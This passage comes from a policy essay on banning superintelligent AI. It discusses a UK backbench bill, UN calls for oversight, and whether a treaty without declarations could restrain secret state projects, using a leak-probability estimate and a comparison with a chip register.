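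To cover a government laboratory, Sobel's bill would need a clause like the one in Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which put the Chemical Weapons Convention into national law and expressly binds the Crown. The Crown can't be guilty of a crime under that act, but a court can declare its conduct unlawful, and individual officials are subject to the same rules as everyone else. To cover secret work in practice, the bill would also need a way for a court or regulator to learn that the work existed.

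According to Stan, Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers up to ten minutes to argue for a proposed law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government has said it doesn't support this one because it is not the right approach. It is unclear from that objection whether ministers would accept limits on their own departments, which Sobel's stated aim of "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created" would require.

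### Calls from companies, lawyers and the UN

Technology executives urged the UN to act in the same week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The international lawyers Koh and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that industry leaders' warnings require urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a "globally inclusive framework" to address the dangers of AI, according to *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026).

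Guterres wants international oversight so that humanity keeps control of the technology. That aim applies to military systems as much as commercial ones, but a "globally inclusive" framework could include every country and still exempt their militaries. The Council of Europe's convention on AI already has an exception for national defense, and negotiators with only a year to finish would be tempted to copy it.

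### How a ban could bind a state without declarations

Suppose that states signed a treaty with one main article, under which each promised never to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone else from doing so. The treaty would cover every agency of every party, including the intelligence services, but no government would have to report any chips. Its supporters could argue that it would still restrain governments, in the following way:

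1. The promise would bind the state itself, so government lawyers would have to advise that a secret project was illegal, and some officials would refuse to work on it.
2. A large project needs many people, and any of them might expose it.
3. Foreign intelligence services would look for violations whether or not the treaty required declarations.
4. A government that expected exposure, followed by sanctions or sabotage, would often decide not to start.

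Such a treaty would also be much easier to negotiate than a register, because no government would have to give its rivals the addresses of its secret data centers. The parties could add declarations later.

The first two premises have some historical support. In 1978 Congress made it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance that the law didn't authorize. President George W. Bush nevertheless approved a secret program of warrantless surveillance in October 2001. In March 2004, Justice Department leaders refused to certify that the program was lawful and prepared to resign, and Bush changed parts of it. The *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. The law and the leak both had an effect, but only after the program had run for years.

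A simple calculation shows when leaks are likely to be quick enough. If each member of a project has the same independent chance of exposing it in a given year, then:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

P is the chance of at least one leak, q is each person's chance of leaking per year, n is the number of people, and t is the length of the project in years. The table assumes q is 0.1%, which is only a guess.

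| People | Length of project | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 year | 3% |
| 300 | 8 months | 18% |
| 300 | 1 year | 26% |
| 300 | 5 years | 78% |
| 1,254 | 1 year | 71% |

The largest team is as large as the one Google credited for Gemini. Eight months is about how long an army would need to quickly build a data center and finish a 10^26 FLOP training run on 10,000 H100s. Leaks are therefore a serious threat to a project that has a thousand people or lasts for years, but a small team working fast would probably avoid one. The real chance of a leak could be higher if many staff were frightened of what they were building, or lower if the government chose loyal people and watched them closely. A leak also has to be believable enough for other governments to act on it.

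### Why other states couldn't check

One objection is that a legal duty does little to reassure a rival who can't see whether a government is obeying it. Arms control treaties without declarations have both succeeded and failed. The 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests required no list of test sites and no inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped the banned tests, and each could check on the others because an explosion in the atmosphere spreads detectable radioactive debris. A biological laboratory produces no such signal, which helped the Soviet Union violate the Biological Weapons Convention in secret.

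Superintelligence is much closer to the biological case, because foreign analysts may find a large data center but can't tell from a satellite image how capable the model inside is.

A ban on an outcome is harder to check than a compute cap. If foreign analysts knew that a site had 10,000 H100s, they could calculate that it might pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. To judge whether the resulting model matched human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", they would have to test it or obtain the owner's test results. Even the owner might not know until training was finished, and could honestly disagree with other governments about which tests mattered.

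A government could also approach superintelligence legally. It could buy chips, hire researchers and train a series of stronger models, claiming at each stage that the latest one was not yet superintelligent. A ban on precursor traits, like the one in the American bill, would make this harder by forbidding some intermediate steps. But it would also prohibit abilities that armies already want, which makes a military exemption more likely.

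### The classified data center

If an intelligence service kept 10,000 H100s at a secret site and began a project to build superintelligence, both a simple ban and a treaty with a complete register would forbid the project. They would differ in what a rival government could do after its satellites found the site.

Under the simple ban, the site is legal. Its owner never promised to report it, and it might only translate intercepted messages. The rival would need evidence about the work inside, probably from an informant or a hacked network. If the rival accused the owner of breaking the ban, the owner could reply that the details were secret, and other countries would have to choose between two governments' unsupported claims.

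Under a register like the one in the MIRI draft, a rival government would only need to show that a building contained unlisted chips. That would be a violation whatever the chips were doing, and it is much easier to prove from power use, purchase records and photographs than what the chips were being used for. A declaration requirement therefore helps even when a government lies, because it makes the hidden hardware illegal as well as the hidden project. Campaigners who leave declarations for later give up this advantage, although even without declarations, a ban that expressly bound the state would be better than one that covered only companies.

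The simple ban would work best if every leader feared superintelligence, since none of them would want to build it. It would work worst between governments that each expected to control superintelligence, because each would suspect that any unexplained data center the other owned was the start of a project to build it. The treaty would give the owner no way to disprove this except by voluntarily opening the site.
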